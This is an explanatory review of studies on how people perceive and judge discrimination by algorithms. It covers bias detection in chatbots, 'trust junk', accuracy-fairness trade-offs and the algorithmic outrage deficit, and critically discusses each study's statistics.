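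If people rely on results to detect discrimination, they need to see results for more than one group, and chatbot users seldom do. Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, had ChatGPT, running the 2022 model GPT-3.5, write 360 stories about a day in the life of people in nine occupations. The prompts did not mention gender, but the main characters were mostly men in technical and manual jobs and mostly women in caregiving jobs. Someone who asks for only one story about an engineer and gets a male character has no evidence of this bias.

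Talukdar and Salmani also surveyed 100 students at a university in Calgary, 71 of them men. Of these students, 89 percent agreed that AI can be biased, but only 41 percent confirmed that they had encountered bias themselves. Another 37 percent were unsure, which is reasonable because a single chatbot answer reveals little. The students answered from memory and did not judge the 360 stories, so the survey cannot show how many had failed to notice bias they encountered.

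People who expect to be stereotyped may notice more bias. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), only two of 25 gender-diverse participants said they had not encountered bias in chatbots, although some of the others knew of it only from friends or websites such as Reddit. Participants found bias more apparent when a prompt was vague or concerned gender or race. They also gave an example from Google Translate, which had translated sentences with gender-neutral Bangla pronouns as "he is playing football" and "she is cooking". The pattern is easier to see in the two translations together than it would be in one alone.

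Telling people that content comes from AI does not seem to make them much more critical of stereotypes. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Some were stereotypes from Google's autocomplete suggestions, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and others were established facts about gender. Fifty-eight participants rated such statements both with and without being told that some came from AI. Their median agreement with the stereotypes was 3 each time. This was a weak test, because participants did not know which statements came from AI. They could also disagree with a stereotype without noticing that a search engine promotes it.

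In an experiment reported by The Conversation (2024), participants were more likely to correct ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them, because they believed those ratings were more biased. Their corrections made the final ratings less biased. The experiment seems to contradict Bonezzi and Ostinelli, but a chance to correct ratings may prompt people to look for bias, whereas reading about a company's promotions does not.

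### The "trust junk" experiment

Accurate information about an algorithm can make people trust it more even when it discriminates. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model they designed to be unfair. "Trust junk" means charts and other material that increase trust in a model without helping anyone assess it.

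The model predicts whether candidates will pass the bar exam, which qualifies lawyers in the United States. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. In data on 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997, its predictions are correct 93.7 percent of the time. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate, since 94.8 percent passed. The two sets of predictions differ only for Black men, so more of the Black men passed than failed.

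Participants recruited online reviewed eight candidates and predicted whether each would pass an exam. They all saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The "Baseline" group of 28 people saw nothing else. The "Model" group of 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The "Everything" group of 28 saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. These profiles showed real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicts every Black man will fail.

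Average trust was 25.3 in the Everything group and 16.8 in the Baseline group. The Model group's average, 20.1, did not differ significantly from either. These figures combine answers to several questions adapted from a scale by Hoffman and colleagues. The paper does not give the range of possible scores, so 25.3 could represent strong or only moderate trust.

The two groups differed by 8.5 points. The published averages and test statistic imply a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, so the effect size (Cohen's d) is about 0.8, well above a medium effect. But with 28 people in each group, this estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from about 3 to 14 points.

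The Everything group also agreed with the model's predictions 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. Correll and colleagues attribute the effects to the amount of information. But the Everything group also saw a different kind of information, including the misleading profiles of similar candidates, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of amount from the effect of kind.

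The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. Participants rated the model from 1 to 7 on racial fairness, gender fairness, bias in general and ethics. Only the racial fairness ratings differed significantly between groups, averaging 3.9 in the Baseline group and 4.8 in each of the others (p = 0.035). If there were no real effects, tests of four unrelated ratings would still produce at least one significant result about 19 percent of the time. These four ratings are probably related, which lowers that figure, but a single result with p = 0.035 is still weak evidence.

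The other three ratings tended in the same direction, and with groups this small, the tests would miss a medium effect more than half the time. The extra information may therefore have made the model seem less biased overall. The ratings do not establish this effect, though, and Correll and colleagues state it more firmly than their tests justify.

Many participants missed the discrimination even without the extra material. In the Baseline group, the average rating for racial fairness was close to the midpoint of 4, although the model failed every Black man. Only 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written comments, and the proportion was lower in the other groups. Similarly, 54 of the 130 people exposed to a biased algorithm in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* noticed the bias. Three of the 83 participants in the trust junk experiment partly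 identified the information the model relied on, and none identified it fully. One participant wrote that the model was fair because "it has no racial or gender bias".

### When do explanations help?

People usually have to compare how a model treats different groups to see that it discriminates. None of the extra material in the trust junk experiment included that comparison. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out statistics that would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender.

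Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard that compares how job recommendation software treats different groups. The software recommends vacancies to 10,000 invented candidates, in a dataset with built-in biases involving age, gender and language fluency. The dashboard scores each group's treatment on four measures of fairness, including demographic parity, and its home page shows the three groups that fare worst.

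The researchers asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to choose an attribute, such as age or gender, and name the group that experienced the most bias. Forty-two people named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Human resources employees did no better than job seekers. Since everyone used the dashboard, the study can't show how many would have found the right group without it.

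Participants could find the group without understanding the dashboard. Their median score on a test of how it worked rose only from 39.6 percent before the tasks to 43.2 percent afterwards, and neither score predicted who would find the right group. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to find it, but the extra time may not have been what helped, because careful people may both take longer and answer better. People who already knew about fairness metrics felt they understood the dashboard better (correlation 0.51), but their test scores were not significantly higher (0.20). Verheyden and colleagues warn that such people may be overconfident when they have to choose between metrics or justify a decision, which requires more than reading off the lowest score.

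An explanation can also affect people's decisions even when it contains no true information about the system. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people granted or denied parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. But the bias figures came from a random number generator, so the charts could not have helped anyone find a real fault in the AI. The researchers had also balanced the recommendations so that they would not favor any group. Decisions were only marginally fairer with the charts than with just the recommendations, so most of the improvement may have come from the recommendations.

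## How strongly do people object, and what would they give up for equal outcomes?

People who know that an algorithm discriminates object to it strongly, whatever their politics. In their work on affirmative algorithms, Lima and colleagues compared reactions to a discriminatory algorithm with reactions to three others in two experiments with US residents, one about hiring (598 people) and one about bail (595 people).

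All participants read about an algorithm that had learned from past human decisions and recommended whom to interview or release. Some read only this, while others also learned how the algorithm treated people with similar qualifications or criminal records. The discriminatory algorithm favored historically privileged groups, the affirmative algorithm favored historically marginalized groups, and the fair algorithm favored nobody. The stories did not name any group or call the algorithms "discriminatory" or "affirmative".

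Participants rated fairness and trust from 0 to 6 and their support for the algorithm from −3 to 3. The table shows how many points each algorithm's average rating fell below the fair algorithm's.

| | Fairness | Trust | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring** | | | |
| Discriminatory | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Affirmative | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| No information | 0.7 | 0.4 (not significant) | 0.6 |
| **Bail** | | | |
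| Discriminatory | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Affirmative | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| No information | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The published statistics imply that fairness ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6. The difference in ratings between the fair and discriminatory algorithms is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for hiring and 1.4 for bail, more than twice the size of a medium effect.

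Part of this gap reflects approval of the fair algorithm rather than disapproval of the discriminatory one. Comparing the discriminatory algorithm with the version without further information helps separate the two. Readers rated the discriminatory algorithm less fair than that version by 1.4 points for hiring (about two-thirds of the full gap) and 1.1 points for bail (about half). This comparison may still understate the disapproval, because some readers probably suspected bias in any algorithm that had learned from past decisions.

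Liberals and conservatives gave the fair algorithm similar ratings. Liberals rated the discriminatory one more harshly, but conservatives also considered it unfair. Gender made no significant difference to how people compared the algorithms.

### The split over affirmative algorithms

Participants disagreed much more about the affirmative algorithm. In the hiring experiment, they rated it 0.9 points fairer on average than the discriminatory algorithm. The published figures imply that this gap was about 1.5 points among the most liberal participants and almost zero among the most conservative, who considered favoritism unfair whichever group it helped.

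In the bail experiment, participants did not rate the affirmative algorithm significantly higher than the discriminatory one. The political pattern was similar but too weak to be significant. The clearest division was by race, with non-White participants rating the affirmative algorithm 0.8 points fairer than White participants did. Lima and colleagues suggest that liberals accept priority for a marginalized group more readily when candidates compete for a job than when a court assesses one person's risk of reoffending.

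They also think people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalized. Someone who believes that no group is marginalized, for example, would see an algorithm that favors "the marginalized" as biased. When the researchers asked participants to name historically marginalized groups, 82 percent mentioned racial or ethnic minorities, 23 percent women or men, 16 percent poor people and 13 percent LGBTQ people. Liberals were more likely to name most of these groups.

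This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Liberals named more groups and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm more, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Participants also named the groups after reading about the algorithm, which could have influenced their answers.

Reading about past injustice did not change participants' ratings of the algorithms, even of an algorithm designed to compensate for that injustice. Some participants first read two paragraphs about discrimination in hiring or bail. In the bail experiment, these paragraphs lowered ratings of the general fairness of bail decisions by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, so participants had absorbed the information.

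### Why a fair rule can look unfair

Participants in these experiments did not have to accept more mistakes, higher prices or fewer loans in return for equal treatment. In practice, equality often requires a trade-off, because groups differ in their *base rates*, the proportion of each group with the outcome that the algorithm predicts.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. In both groups, the bank's algorithm approves 90 percent of the applicants who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default.

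| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 54 | 27 |
| Approved and would default | 8 | 14 |
| Total approved | 62 | 41 |

The algorithm satisfies equal opportunity, which requires it to approve the same proportion of qualified applicants in each group. But it violates demographic parity because it approves 62 percent of group A and 41 percent of group B. It also fails a third test, which requires approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay. About 87 percent of approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 66 percent in group B.

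The bank could equalize the approval rates by approving another 21 people in group B. Only three of the rejected applicants in that group would repay, so at least 18 of the new loans would go to people who default. The proportion of correct decisions across both groups would fall from 84.5 percent to at most 77 percent.

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to design a decision algorithm. An *equal treatment* algorithm leaves out characteristics such as race and gender and applies the same rule to everyone. An *equal impact* algorithm makes adjustments to reduce the gap in outcomes between groups, usually at some loss of accuracy.

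They describe a bank that uses one cutoff score for everyone and approves 83 percent of the qualified applicants in one group but 60 percent in the other. Lowering the cutoff for everyone raises the second group's rate to 80 percent, but accuracy falls from 70 percent to 55 percent. If the bank lowers the cutoff only for the disadvantaged group, accuracy falls only to 65 percent, but the bank treats the two groups differently and may break the law.

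### How much accuracy would people give up?

Mourali and colleagues tested public support for the two designs with a *conjoint experiment*, in which participants repeatedly choose between options whose features vary at random. Because each feature varies independently, researchers can estimate how much it affects people's choices by averaging over the other features.

The researchers recruited 1,975 US adults, roughly matched to the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each made 12 choices between algorithms on behalf of a lender, an insurer or a healthcare provider, for a total of 23,700 choices. In one example, the equal treatment algorithm was 90 percent accurate but 20 percent more likely to misclassify women than men, while the equal impact algorithm was 80 percent accurate. They also varied which group was disadvantaged, the severity of the consequences, the supply of loans or other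 benefits, and which algorithm the company already used.

Participants chose equal impact 53.5 percent of the time. Accuracy had the largest effect, with support falling from 65 percent when equal impact reduced accuracy by 5 percentage points to 39 percent when it reduced accuracy by 20. Support for equal impact rose with the size of the disparity, from 47 percent when the equal treatment algorithm was 5 percent more likely to misclassify the disadvantaged group to 61 percent when it was 20 percent more likely. No other feature changed support by more than about 4 points.

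Participants may not have understood what phrases like "20 percent more likely to be misclassified" meant, so Mourali and colleagues ran a second experiment with more concrete descriptions. The 594 participants had to pass a comprehension test before choosing between two loan algorithms. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly rejected 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly rejected 15 of every 100 in both groups.

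| Accuracy lost | First experiment: choices for equal impact | Second experiment: typical participant's probability of choosing it | Second experiment: estimated share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Not tested | 83% | 71% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% | 61% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% | 43% |
| 15 points | Not tested | 15% | 27% |
| 20 points | 39% | Excluded | Excluded |

The researchers excluded the 20-point level from the second experiment because a typing error had given one algorithm an error rate of 917 percent.

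The third column gives the published estimates, which are the probabilities that a participant with typical views would choose equal impact, not the percentage of participants who chose it. The last column gives the percentages implied by the published variance, which are closer to half because views varied widely. On those figures, the two experiments agree fairly well. A majority will give up 5 points of accuracy, opinion is divided at 10, and most people refuse at 15 or 20.

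People will give up more to remove a larger disparity. In the second experiment, a typical participant's probability of choosing equal impact was 29 percent when the gap in wrongful rejections was 4 points, 50 percent when it was 10 and 73 percent when it was 20.

It also matters who would lose out. Fifteen is the average of 5 and 25, so if there are equal numbers of qualified men and women, both algorithms wrongly reject the same number of people. The extra mistakes must then be loans to people who default, which cost the bank money. Qualified men also lose, because their rate of wrongful rejection triples. Participants read that accuracy increases the bank's profits, but they may not have realized that qualified applicants as a whole would be no worse off.

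Political differences were large too. In the first experiment, a typical Democrat had an estimated 66 percent probability of choosing equal impact, compared with 33 percent for a typical Republican. Democrats preferred equal impact unless it lowered accuracy by 20 points. Republicans preferred equal treatment, except that they were evenly divided when equal impact lowered accuracy by only 5 points. In the results by party, Republicans did not favor equal impact even at the largest disparity tested, although Mourali and colleagues conclude that conservatives did when the inequality was great enough.

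Republicans who chose equal treatment were not necessarily endorsing the kind of discrimination that conservatives condemned in Lima and colleagues' experiments, where the algorithm openly favored privileged groups. The equal treatment algorithm ignored group membership but still produced unequal results. Its name may also have made it more appealing, since "equal treatment" sounds fair.

### When does a gap between groups seem justified?

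People's judgments also depend on what they think caused the gap. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) discusses data on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of White defendants. When base rates differ like this, an algorithm's accuracy and error rates will usually differ between the groups even if it applies the same rule to everyone, a problem called *infra-marginality*. But the difference in base rates may itself reflect bias, because rearrests depend on whom the police watch as well as on who reoffends.

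To test how such differences affect people's judgments, Tong and colleagues asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" was 88 percent accurate, and one trained only on "Race B" was 78 percent accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible models for both groups:

- 88 percent accuracy for both races
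- 83 percent accuracy for both races
- 88 percent accuracy for Race A and 78 percent for Race B

The 28 questions varied the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of training data for each race. When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants didn't know their accuracy, participants preferred a combined model that worked equally well for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the combined model that preserved the gap. They rated it significantly higher than the model that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over the model that raised both races to the higher accuracy was less certain.

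The last comparison was surprisingly close. A model that is 88 percent accurate for everyone helps Race B without harming Race A, so nobody has a reason to prefer the unequal one. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original accuracies as a reference point. Participants may also have found the better model unrealistic. In either case, their ratings seem to reflect what they expected a model to achieve as well as what they considered fair.

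When the race with lower accuracy also had less training data, participants rated the three combined models similarly. They more clearly preferred the model that kept the accuracy gap when that race had more data. Participants may have seen a shortage of data as a fault that developers should fix, but taken poor accuracy despite plentiful data as a sign that cancer was harder to detect in that group.

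The experiment tests reactions to base rates only indirectly, because participants saw accuracy figures instead. Tong and colleagues worried that base rates would confuse people. If only 1 percent of patients have cancer, for example, a useless model that always predicts "no cancer" is 99 percent accurate.

The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists, student dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish and another 109 failed quality checks. Most of the remaining 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. Each participant rated all three models, but the statistical tests treated the ratings as if they came from different people, so the significance levels are only approximate.

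### Other prices

People may refuse to give up accuracy for equality because they regard inaccurate decisions as unfair in themselves. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about AI systems for insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Some participants chose among four versions of a biased system, ranging from the most biased, which was otherwise correct, to an unbiased one that gave "highly incorrect" results. Depending on the scenario, 68 to 80 percent chose one of the two more accurate but more biased versions, including 37 to 45 percent who chose the most biased.

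In their comments, participants said that wrong results were unfair to everyone, whereas favoring a small group did little harm to others. They were less protective of privacy. In the hiring scenario, 76 percent preferred to reduce the bias even if this made it easier for the employer to learn which applicants had a criminal background. But in the mortgage scenario, where the information at risk was whether an applicant belonged to a minority, 60 percent put privacy first.

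We can infer little from these results about tolerance of racism or sexism, because the system favored brunettes and hair color has no comparable history of discrimination. Bosri and colleagues also deliberately wrote that the AI "favors" brunettes, since harsher wording might have led participants to give the answer that seemed more respectable. Some participants said that favoring one group was better than marginalizing another, although the effect on everyone else can be the same.

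Support for equality is stronger when the trade-off is a less efficient public service. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues studied online advertising for food assistance in San Diego, where reaching Spanish speakers costs more than reaching English speakers (*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, 2023). In one scenario, spending a day's budget entirely on English-language ads would bring in about 39 applicants, including three Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish-language ads would bring in about 20, including 13 Spanish speakers. In a survey of 1,532 Democrats and Republicans, respondents generally preferred to enroll fewer people in total so that more Spanish speakers could enroll. This preference held across age, gender, race and party.

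In two polls, respondents considered how to allocate free rides to court in an imaginary area where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse, so serving them would mean fewer rides overall and more people in jail for missing court. In *Learning to be Fair* (2021), the vast majority of a representative US sample would give up some efficiency to provide more rides to Black clients. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), only 19 percent of 144 respondents chose the policy that minimized the number of people in jail, and the most popular option divided the rides in proportion to the population.

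These respondents were distributing help, and the people who would benefit from a more equal policy were easy to identify. Nobody would receive a false assessment, whereas applicants do when a lending or insurance algorithm becomes less accurate. This difference may explain why Republicans and Democrats agreed about food assistance but not about equal impact algorithms.

Although people broadly condemn discrimination, most would accept only a small loss of accuracy to reduce a gap between groups, and Republicans are reluctant to accept even that. It is less clear how much people would give up to stop an algorithm from openly favoring White people or men. In Lima and colleagues' study, ending such favoritism required no sacrifice, the equal treatment algorithms involved no such favoritism, and Bosri and colleagues asked only about brunettes.

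## Is discrimination by an algorithm judged less harshly than discrimination by a person?

People usually feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Bigman and colleagues predicted this difference and call it the *algorithmic outrage deficit*. It is typically small to medium, and people still condemn the algorithm strongly. The deficit is less consistent when people judge the organization behind the decision. In a large Dutch experiment, citizens held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person.

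Bigman and colleagues attribute the deficit to perceived motives. An employer who rejects a woman in favor of a man may be prejudiced or may consider the man better qualified, so observers look for clues about the employer's motives. Earlier research found that people see software as having less of a mind than a human, and especially less ability to feel emotion. An algorithm should therefore seem less likely to dislike women, and its decision should cause less anger.

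There were also reasons to expect people to judge discrimination by an algorithm more harshly. An algorithm can harm far more applicants than one manager can. People also tend to judge unusual acts more harshly than common ones, and few employers were letting algorithms make hiring decisions. If novelty does add to outrage, the gap between outrage at human discrimination and the weaker outrage at algorithmic discrimination may grow as automated hiring becomes familiar.

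### The main experiments

The first AeonTech study tested whether people see less prejudice in an algorithm than in a person. Its 230 participants gave ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating for prejudiced motivation was 54 for the algorithm and 72 for the human resources specialist (d = 0.69). Participants also rated the algorithm as more objective (51 vs. 25) and its behavior as less discriminatory (80 vs. 89).

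Statements such as "is sexist" might suggest prejudice to people who would not otherwise have thought of it. Bigman and colleagues therefore gave another 216 people a story about a credit decision and asked them to explain the decision in their own words. A husband and wife who owned everything equally applied for credit cards. The husband got a limit of $10,000 and the wife $500, and an audit found that the decision-maker systematically favored men.

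Two coders rated each explanation from 1 (clearly statistics) to 5 (clearly sexism) without knowing the hypothesis or whether a bank employee or an algorithm had set the limits. The average was 4.35 for the employee and 3.55 for the algorithm. Earlier coders had hardly agreed with each other, so the researchers rewrote the instructions and recruited new coders. Both sets of ratings led to the same conclusion.

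The main test of the deficit used the AeonTech story again, with 770 participants after exclusions.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Algorithm | Person | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
| Prejudiced motivation | 59.4 | 74.7 | 0.58 |
| Intention not to hire women | 54.1 | 74.8 | 0.69 |

Average outrage was well above the midpoint in both groups, so the algorithm reduced outrage without coming close to removing it.

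### Adding participants after a first result

This clear result came from a second attempt. Bigman and colleagues first recruited 240 people and found no significant difference in outrage (p = 0.098). They then increased the sample to about 800. In a later study about an algorithm's programmers, they again found no significant difference between the algorithm and the person among the first 480 people (p = 0.115), and then doubled the sample.

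Adding participants only after a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely. If there were no real effect, testing 240 people and then 800 would produce a significant result about 9 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

Bigman and colleagues disclosed both extensions and pointed out that they had preregistered each one, recording their plan before collecting the extra data. They also noted that the results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run several tests. With two tests, for example, each result needs a p-value below 0.025 instead of 0.05. The final p-values were below 0.001 in the main study and 0.006 in the study of programmers, so the extra testing is unlikely to explain the deficit.

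The size of the effect is less certain. The effect works out to a d of about 0.2 for the first 240 people in the main study, so it must have been about 0.5 for the people added later. Chance could produce a gap that large, but the gap is a reason not to treat 0.42 as a precise estimate.

### Does the deficit recur?

Bigman and colleagues found the deficit in five more experiments and in the study of Norwegian technology workers. Most of these described Amazon putting either a man or a program called CompNet in charge of hiring engineers. In the version about race, the decision-maker penalized any résumé containing the word "Black", as in "Black People in STEM". In the version about age, it did not hire engineers over 40. Participants rated their outrage from 1 to 7 on the broader measure, which also covers whether the discrimination was unjust, immoral and wrong.

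| Discrimination and sample | Participants | Algorithm | Person | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, first experiment | 113 | 5.55 | 6.42 | 0.80 |
| Race, second experiment | 215 | 5.74 | 6.19 | 0.39 |
| Age | 228 | 5.40 | 5.83 | 0.34 |
| Gender, online sample | 229 | 5.62 | 6.20 | 0.46 |
| Gender, UK sample | 1,275 | 5.93 | 6.22 | 0.26 |
| Gender, Norwegian technology workers | 155 | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |

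The large effect in the first row is probably an overestimate. That experiment was the smallest and the first that Bigman and colleagues ran, and they did not preregister it. When they repeated the story about race with almost twice as many people, the effect fell by half. The UK sample, which roughly matched the national population, was by far the largest and had the smallest effect. The average of the six results, weighted by sample size, is about 0.33.

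The difference in outrage may be larger than the ratings show. Average outrage at the person was often above 6 out of 7, and participants who chose 7 could not express any more. This limit also affected ratings of outrage at the algorithm, but less often because they were lower.

The Norwegian participants worked at five companies that supply technology to banks and other financial firms, and they imagined the discrimination happening at their own company. Bigman and colleagues wanted to know whether people judged the algorithm less harshly because they knew little about algorithms. The difference was larger among people who said they knew more about AI, and it was not significant among those who said they knew least.

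This evidence is limited because participants rated their own knowledge by comparing themselves with the average Norwegian. Among those who read about the algorithm, the link between knowledge and lower outrage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The researchers had not preregistered this study either, and did not ask participants about prejudiced motivation. They therefore could not tell whether the more knowledgeable workers were less outraged because they saw less prejudice in the algorithm or for another reason, such as confidence that engineers could fix it.

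### Less credit for helping women

If people find an algorithm's discrimination less offensive because they attribute weaker motives to it, they should also admire it less when it does good. Bigman and colleagues tested this by asking 211 people to evaluate two technology companies, one that used an algorithm to rate applicants and one that used a person. Half the participants read that both companies were among the worst 5 percent for hiring women, and the other half read that both were among the best.

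| Average evaluation of the company, 0 to 100 | Used an algorithm | Used a person |
|---|---|---|
| Blame, punishment and anger for hiring few women | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Praise, reward and happiness for hiring many women | 41.9 | 50.8 |
| Blame, punishment and anger for hiring many women | 28.2 | 20.2 |

As the researchers predicted, the company with the algorithm received less blame for hiring few women and less praise for hiring many. The last row shows that it also received more blame for hiring many women. An algorithm without strong motives should not attract this extra blame, and Bigman and colleagues call the result unexpected. A general dislike of automated hiring would explain both the extra blame and the smaller praise, but not the milder response to discrimination.

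In the story about hiring many women, the algorithm or person "systematically evaluated" women more positively than men, which some participants may have considered discrimination against men. Lima and colleagues found that people disagree sharply about hiring algorithms that favor a marginalized group. The result may therefore show that a company gets less credit for favoring women when an algorithm makes the decisions than when a person does, and it may not apply to treating women and men equally.

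### Legal liability

The deficit could also affect how jurors judge a company. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that female applicants were suing AeonTech under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which prohibits employment discrimination, and that such lawsuits required proof of intentional prejudice. On a scale from 0 to 100, their support for holding the company liable averaged 49 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a person had (d = 0.61).

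This effect is larger than most of those for outrage, but the question was closely tied to motive. Participants indicated whether they would support a verdict that the company "had discriminatory intent" and whether it had "acted out of intentional prejudice". They had just rated the prejudiced motivation of the algorithm or person, and those who saw less prejudice in the algorithm would probably also see less evidence of intent.

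The participants may have reasonably applied the rule they had read, since a company can use a biased algorithm without wanting to exclude women. American law also allows some claims based on discriminatory effects, without proof of intent. The experiment suggests that plaintiffs may find intent harder to prove when an algorithm discriminates, but it does not test whether people would excuse the company under a rule about effects.

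### Does perceived prejudice cause the outrage?

In the main experiment, participants attributed 15.3 fewer points of prejudiced motivation to the algorithm than to the person. Each additional point of perceived prejudice was associated with 0.85 more points of outrage, so this difference predicts a drop in outrage of about 13 points, close to the actual drop of 12.3. Perceived prejudice can therefore statistically explain the whole drop, and it remained important when the analysis also included perceived intention.

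This fits the proposed explanation but does not establish it, since outrage could also lead people to attribute worse motives. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.76 between ratings of prejudice and outrage within each group, so participants may barely have distinguished between the two. Some may also have been less outraged at the algorithm because they were less convinced that it had discriminated, but the main study did not measure whether they believed it had.

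#### Sexist and egalitarian programmers

The study of programmers is a better test. Each of its 783 participants read one of four versions of the story about Amazon. In two versions, an outside company called Beyond Computers had developed the algorithm. One described the company as hostile to women, with lower pay for women and a programming staff that was 95 percent male. The other described it as founded and managed by women, with equal pay and equal numbers of male and female programmers.

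| Decision-maker | Prejudiced motivation, 1 to 7 | Moral outrage, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm with no information about its programmers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The sexist company's algorithm caused about as much outrage as the person did, so the gap in outrage between algorithm and person disappeared. The egalitarian company's algorithm caused much less outrage, although it had discriminated in the same way.

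Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a *halo effect*, in which an opinion about one thing spreads to something connected with it. Participants may have disliked the sexist company and judged everything it made more harshly. The company's unequal pay was a second injustice, which could also have angered them whatever they thought of the algorithm.

Motive may still be central to this result. Participants may have assumed that sexist programmers had put their views into the software, in which case they were responding to human prejudice that reached the applicants through an algorithm. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people care about prejudice somewhere behind a decision than that they care about prejudice in the algorithm itself.

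#### A humanlike algorithm

To avoid the problem of the programmers' reputation, Bigman and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same AeonTech algorithm. One group read that it was "just like a human being" and developed its own tastes and opinions. Another read that it was a tool for calculations. The researchers expected the humanlike version to seem more prejudiced and therefore cause more outrage.

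Only the first prediction was correct. The 737 participants attributed more prejudiced motivation to the humanlike algorithm than to the tool (averages of 59.8 and 46.4, d = 0.43), but their average outrage was about the same (51.8 for the humanlike algorithm and 52.1 for the tool).

Bigman and colleagues propose that the humanlike description increased outrage by making the algorithm seem prejudiced, but also reduced it by encouraging trust and forgiveness, so the two effects canceled out. Using a mediation analysis, they estimate that the description raised outrage by about 9 points through perceived prejudice and lowered it by about 9 points through everything else. Other studies have linked humanlike machines to trust and forgiveness, but this one measured neither.

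The same numbers would appear if perceived prejudice had no effect on outrage and angry people simply tended to describe an algorithm as more prejudiced. Making the algorithm seem humanlike would then raise ratings of prejudice but leave outrage unchanged, as happened here. The mediation analysis would still multiply the increase in perceived prejudice by the correlation between prejudice and outrage, producing a positive effect. Because total outrage had not changed, it would also produce an equally large negative effect.

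The sample was large enough that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in outrage, about −5 to 5 points, excludes the 9-point increase that perceived prejudice alone should have produced. Either something else offset that increase, as Bigman and colleagues suggest, or prejudice affects outrage less than their explanation implies. The study of programmers supports the first possibility, unless the halo effect explains its results.

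Other explanations remain untested. For example, Bigman and colleagues note that people may be less outraged because an algorithm is easier to correct than a prejudiced person. They do not call the outrage deficit irrational. Many people think that deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm, which gives them a reason to judge a biased program less severely than a manager who dislikes women.

### Replications in China

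Chinese researchers Xu, Yu and Peng (2022) also found that participants wanted to punish an algorithm less than a person for discriminating. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* reports six experiments on discrimination by gender, education, ethnicity and age. Participants rated, among other things, how much they wanted to punish the algorithm or person.

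The first experiment used a version of the credit card story in which a bank gave a husband a limit of 50,000 yuan and his wife, who had the same income, 30,000 yuan. The desire to punish averaged 4.97 out of 7 when an algorithm made the decision and 5.29 when a bank employee did, a difference that was not quite significant (d = 0.27, p = 0.073). Unlike the American version, the story did not mention an audit that found a pattern. Readers had to infer discrimination from one couple, and Bonezzi and Ostinelli's research suggests that they would infer it less readily from an algorithm's decision. The second experiment, on education, found a significant difference (d = 0.38).

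Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to free will, arguing that people want to punish only those who could have acted otherwise. In one experiment, the desire to punish averaged 4.98 for a person, 4.56 for an algorithm described as having free will and 3.94 for an algorithm described as lacking it. In another, they strengthened or weakened participants' belief in free will, and the gap between person and algorithm was significant only when that belief was strong.

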